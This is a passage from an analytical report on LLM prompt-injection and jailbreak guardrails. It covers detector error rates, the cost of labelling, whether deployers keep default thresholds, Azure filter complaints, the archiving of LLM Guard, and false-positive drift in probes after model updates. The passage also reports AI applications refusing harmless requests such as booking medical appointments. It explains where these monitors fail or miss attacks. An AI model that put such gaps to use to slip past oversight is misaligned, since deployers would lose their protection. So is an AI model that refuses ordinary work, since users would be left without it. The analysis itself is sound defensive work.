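Geada could do this quickly because the prompts were already labeled as ones to block or allow. He warns against testing only on attacks, since a guardrail that blocked every message would then score 100%. But including harmless prompts doesn't make the mix realistic. The published rates imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks and that 97.9% of the DeBERTa check's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 7% of its flags would be correct in an application where 0.2% of prompts are attacks.

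Borrowed labels can again lead to overlap between test and training data. Red Hat's benchmark includes jackhhao's jailbreak-classification dataset, which Protect AI lists among the training sources for its DeBERTa detector. Geada's article doesn't specify which DeBERTa detector he used, but if it was Protect AI's, it may have been trained on some of the test data.

A deployer who wants performance figures for their own application has to supply the labels. Each line of the data file for OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* contains a text and a true-or-false answer for each check the deployer is testing. Labelling 1,000 messages for five checks means 5,000 decisions, although many will be obvious. For the jailbreak check, the text can be a whole conversation, which takes longer to read. The tool then calculates precision, recall and F1, and its benchmark mode can compare several judging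 models.

The number of messages depends on the precision the deployer needs. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 harmless messages. At 20 seconds each, that is about six hours of reading. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within five points takes only about 140 attacks, but finding them usually takes longer. At a base rate of 0.2%, the deployer would have to read about 70,000 messages to find 140 attacks, which would take nearly 400 hours.

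Reviewing only flagged messages, as in Cloudflare's procedure, takes far less time than reviewing every message. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages a day, the check flags about 318, which a reviewer could read in under two hours. Finding the two missed attacks among the other 9,682 would take about 54 hours. To estimate the detection rate, deployers will therefore usually have to write attacks themselves or take them from public collections, and the result may differ from the rate for the attacks they actually receive.

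The reviewer also needs permission to read users' messages and enough knowledge to recognise an injection. If the deployer uses the labelled messages to choose the threshold, they need a second labelled set to measure its error rates, because the rates on the first set will tend to be lower than on new traffic.

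## Do deployers change the defaults, and what happens when a package changes or is abandoned?

A search found no studies that measured whether most deployers of guardrail packages keep the defaults. The closest evidence comes from tools that check source code, which developers have used for decades and whose settings are often public.

Download counts are only weak evidence of whether deployers change the defaults. Over three months, about 39% of the downloads of Protect AI's LLM Guard from PyPI, the main site for Python packages, were of older releases. Version 0.3.15, which Gakh and Bahsi tested, accounted for 20%. Some deployers evidently keep installing a specific version, which keeps the defaults from changing. But the counts include automated downloads, so one project that reinstalls the package for every test run could account for thousands. The counts also don't show whether anyone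 set a different threshold.

A count of how often public code sets the threshold for LLM Guard's injection check would be hard to interpret. A deployer who copied the 0.5 from Protect AI's documentation would seem to have changed the default of 0.92, even if they never thought about it. Another might have tested several values, settled on 0.92 and left the parameter out. OpenAI's jailbreak check requires every deployer to set a threshold, so a deployer using 0.7 could have chosen it deliberately or copied it from the example.

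### Settings files for code checkers

Static analysis tools read source code without running it and warn about likely bugs, security flaws and poor style. Like guardrail packages, they come with default rules and can produce many false positives. *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (Beller, Bholanath and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of 168,214 settings files for nine of these tools, mostly from GitHub, and compares the files for six of the tools with the defaults.

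| Tool | Language | Files compared | Files that kept every default |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSHint | JavaScript | 104,914 | 9.7% |
| RuboCop | Ruby | 9,579 | 17.7% |
| ESLint | JavaScript | 4,274 | 13.8% |
| Pylint | Python | 3,951 | 46.7% |
| FindBugs | Java | 2,057 | 7.0% |
| JSL | JavaScript | 848 | 5.4% |

About 88% of these files changed at least one default, but Beller and colleagues describe the files as close to the defaults because a typical file changed only one rule. Both can be true because the tools have so many rules. JSHint has 253, and if each project had a 1% chance of changing each rule, independently of the others, 92% of the files (1 − 0.99^253) would contain a change. Any particular rule would keep its default in 99% of them. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often deployers change one particular setting, such as a guardrail's threshold.

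The sample also leaves out many projects that keep the defaults, since they may have no settings file. The researchers counted a rule that was already on as adjusted if a file mentioned it, so some of these "changes" may only restate the default.

Just over 80% of the files never changed after creation. Some presumably belonged to new or abandoned projects, so the share for long-running projects may be lower. A third of the changes came within a week of the file's creation. If guardrail deployers behave the same way, most will choose their settings before seeing much real traffic and never change them.

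A more recent study, *Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (Nocera, Fucci and Scanniello, 2025), found more customisation than the common belief suggests. It examined 321 active GitHub projects that use SonarQube Cloud, a hosted code checker. Its "quality gate" is a set of conditions that code must meet, such as a minimum security rating. Of the 265 projects whose settings the researchers could read, 145 (55%) used the built-in gate and 120 (45%) used a customised one.

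Nearly half of the customised gates, 57 of the 120, were defaults set by the project's own organisation, so the people running those projects may have changed nothing themselves. The same could happen with guardrails in a company where a security team configures a gateway for everyone. Each application team would keep the default it received, which might be quite different from the package's.

Most customised gates also kept much of the original gate. Judging from the published counts, 96 of the 120 still had a condition on the security of new code, and 60 still had one on how much of it the tests cover. Nocera and colleagues recorded which conditions each gate contained but not the limits set for them, so their figures can't show how many projects changed only a threshold.

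### What developers say they do

Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?*, surveyed developers about tools that search code for security flaws. They recruited nearly all participants through a paid survey service and removed anyone who claimed to use tools that don't exist. Of the 164 users who answered the question about settings, 89 (54%) had not configured their tools. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 62%, so the survey doesn't firmly establish that most users keep the defaults.

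Among SonarQube users, 41% had configured the tool. This is close to the 45% rate of gate customisation on GitHub, although that rate is for projects rather than people.

Newcomers were much less likely to have changed anything.

| Experience with these tools | Had configured them |
|---|---|
| Less than a year | 6 of 32 (19%) |
| 1 to 5 years | 57 of 106 (54%) |
| 6 to 10 years | 9 of 21 (43%) |
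| 11 years or more | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Those who did configure their tools mainly wanted to find more flaws. Fifty ranked this as their main reason, and only seven chose reducing warnings. They also switched rules on more often than off. If false alarms were the main reason to change a setting, they would have switched rules off more often.

### How far this carries over to guardrails

Guardrail deployers may be less likely to change a threshold than these studies suggest. LLM Guard first appeared in August 2023, so few people have long experience with such packages. In the survey, newcomers mostly kept the defaults. A wrong setting is also harder to notice. A developer who gets a warning about their own code can read the line and decide whether the warning is right, which takes three to eight minutes on average, according to earlier research cited by Beller and colleagues. A guardrail deployer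 has to read other people's messages, which they may not have permission to do, and gets no warning about attacks the check missed.

On the other hand, a false alarm from a code checker usually wastes a developer's time, while one from a guardrail can stop a customer from using the product, so deployers are under more pressure to change the guardrail's settings. The change can also be easy, since many checks have a single threshold rather than a long list of rules to review.

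The code-checker studies also cover mainly open-source projects, while many guardrails run in private applications whose settings outsiders can't see. The studies support at most a rough expectation that many deployers change something at installation and few revisit it. They are not enough to estimate what percentage of deployers change guardrail thresholds.

### What prompts a change on Azure

Some deployers look for a different setting because they think the defaults are blocking legitimate data. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, Rehman (2025) reports that Azure's default filters sometimes blocked or altered the customer phone numbers that bots were handling, so some emails lacked the conversation and some text messages contained wrong values. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying a custom filter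 with different severity levels, then applying for looser filtering if that didn't help. It isn't clear that either would have worked, because the default policy has no category for personal data and something else may have caused the problem.

*Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes an application that still refused harmless requests, including ones about booking medical appointments, after Mujtaba loosened the filters for violence and self-harm. Another user recommended turning off the checks for jailbreaks and indirect attacks, and a Microsoft moderator agreed. Moving the model to a different Azure region reportedly ended the refusals. The filter settings therefore may not have been the cause, and turning off the attack checks could have removed protection without ending the refusals.

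In *Azure OpenAI API - content filtering problems*, Bell (2026) reports loosening the filters as far as possible, but they still blocked a prompt in which Bell's team could find nothing high-risk. In *Azure OpenAI API: Inconsistent false positive jailbreak detection for benign user prompt*, a user asked a bot to send a report on the 10th of each month, and the filter treated the request as a jailbreak. The jailbreak check gives a yes-or-no verdict, so the deployer had no severity level to adjust.

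In February 2026, Lee, a customer who works for LG Electronics, suspected that sensitive prompts were getting through a filter set to a high threshold, Azure's most permissive level. Microsoft supplied settings that blocked them.

Four of these five posts are about legitimate requests that an application refused, which fits the idea that deployers notice false positives more readily than missed attacks. But support threads can't show how often deployers change the defaults, because people who are content with them or who changed them without difficulty have little reason to post.

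### When a new release changes a default

A new default affects only deployers who install the new release and haven't set the value in their own code. When Guardrails AI changed its default action from logging a failure to raising an exception, upgrading would have changed nothing for a deployer who had specified "noop". NVIDIA tells deployers in its tutorial to write NeMo's two perplexity thresholds into their configuration, so deployers who follow it would keep the old thresholds even if NVIDIA found better ones.

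Deployers who carefully choose their own threshold risk having it applied to scores from a different model, because it stays in place if the maintainers replace the detector, as LLM Guard's did several times. The maintainers may adjust the default threshold at the same time, but that only helps deployers who kept it.

### LLM Guard after its last release

LLM Guard's defaults will not change again unless someone else takes over the project. Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that its GitHub repository became read-only on July 9, 2026. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a replacement and so benefits if deployers leave LLM Guard. But Cankurt also lists the project as archived, and adds that Protect AI no longer maintains the detectors it published on Hugging Face.

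Protect AI's PyPI page still offers LLM Guard 0.3.16, released in May 2025, and both Ben and Cankurt say the usual installation command still works. Someone who follows an old tutorial can therefore add the package to a new application without visiting the archived repository.

Archiving a package doesn't directly affect its error rates, because the same detector with the same threshold will give the same verdict on the same message next year. But the traffic can change, including the attacks. Ben argues that a fixed detector gets worse as attackers develop new methods, which is plausible, although the article gives no measurements for LLM Guard. The last detector replacement in the changelog dates from April 2024, so the detector had stopped changing long before July 2026.

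The clearer drawback is that deployers miss out on better detectors. In Liu's test, with false positives held at 1%, LLM Guard's detector caught 0.5% of the attacks on AgentDojo, while the best of the fifteen detectors caught 82.2%. Nobody will now build a newer detector into LLM Guard and choose a suitable threshold for it. Deployers can still change the threshold and load a different model, but then they have to do the testing themselves.

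They may also have to rely on other people's examples, which can contain mistakes. Cankurt's and Ben's examples both call the injection check without setting a threshold, so they use the package's default. Cankurt's code receives the cleaned-up prompt, the verdicts and the scores from LLM Guard, in that order. Ben's code treats the third result, the scores, as the verdict. Python treats any non-empty collection as true, so this code would accept every prompt, including those the injection check had flagged.

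Switching packages doesn't necessarily bring better defaults. PyPI hosts *LLM Guard Rails*, a self-described maintained copy of the project. A copy starts with the original's code, including its thresholds, so a deployer would need to check whether the new maintainers have reviewed them. Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI for new applications, but their checks calculate scores differently, so a deployer could not simply carry over a threshold of 0.92.

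### The same threshold on an updated model

With LLM Guard, the detector and the threshold both stay fixed. A different problem arises when the threshold stays fixed but the model that produces the scores changes. Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Their guardrail is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. If a new version of the model computes different numbers for the same prompts, the probe's scores can shift.

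For each test, Shire and Kim trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then switched to the updated model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them also on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell to half or less in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The table shows six of these cases.

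| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
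| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier is an average over 1,000 splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these rates.) The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, so the update had an effect like lowering the threshold. In the last row, the update had the opposite effect, and the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts.

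The AUC depends only on how the prompts rank, and it hardly moved in any of the cases. A shift in all the scores can still change the false-positive rate a lot. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate at threshold T is then

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A threshold that flags 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new mean, and the rate rises to about 9%. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the rate falls to about 0.04%.

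Updates can also spread the scores out. In one set of 63 tests, the changes in the mean and spread together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57, compared with 46 for the change in the mean alone.

The ten doublings probably overstate the risk for a typical deployer. Nine of them came from the ten cases that started with a base model, a version not yet trained to follow instructions. Few deployers would set up a guardrail on one. The other eight cases were four ordinary upgrades of chat models and four later steps within a model's training. Of the four upgrades, one doubled the false-positive rate, one cut it by about 95%, and two had little effect. Four upgrades are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that upgrading a chat model can move the error rates in either direction.

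An average can also hide a larger change for some users. After the Phi upgrade, the false-positive rate on the main test prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, about 2.2 times as often as before.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a value that flagged 1% of them. They report the results for nine of the ten cases that started with a base model, and in all nine the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. For the Mistral update in the first row, the reset also eliminated the increase in detection. The probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts afterwards, somewhat less than the 39.6% before the update.

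No package in the earlier comparisons uses this kind of probe, and Shire and Kim make no claims about any deployed system. A detector such as ProtectAI v2 runs its own model on the text, so changing the application's main model doesn't affect it. The closest parallel is a check that prompts a language model for a score, as OpenAI's and Guardrails AI's do. If the deployer changes the judging model, or its provider updates the model without changing its name, the threshold stays the same but the scores come from a different model. The effect can be large, as Rebuff's very different results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o show.

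A deployer can look for such a change by keeping a set of harmless messages and counting how many the check flags before and after each update. In a wider comparison covering many layers of each model, this count identified 94% of the cases in which an update had at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, and raised a false alarm in 11% of the other cases. A test based on the AUC identified only 2% of the cases with a doubled or halved rate.

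There have to be enough stored messages, and they have to resemble the application's current traffic, or the new threshold won't suit it. With 1,000 messages, the ten highest scores determine a threshold meant to flag 1% of messages, and chance alone could leave the true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A reset also works only if the scores are spread out enough, and the scores from OpenAI's default judging model don't seem to be.
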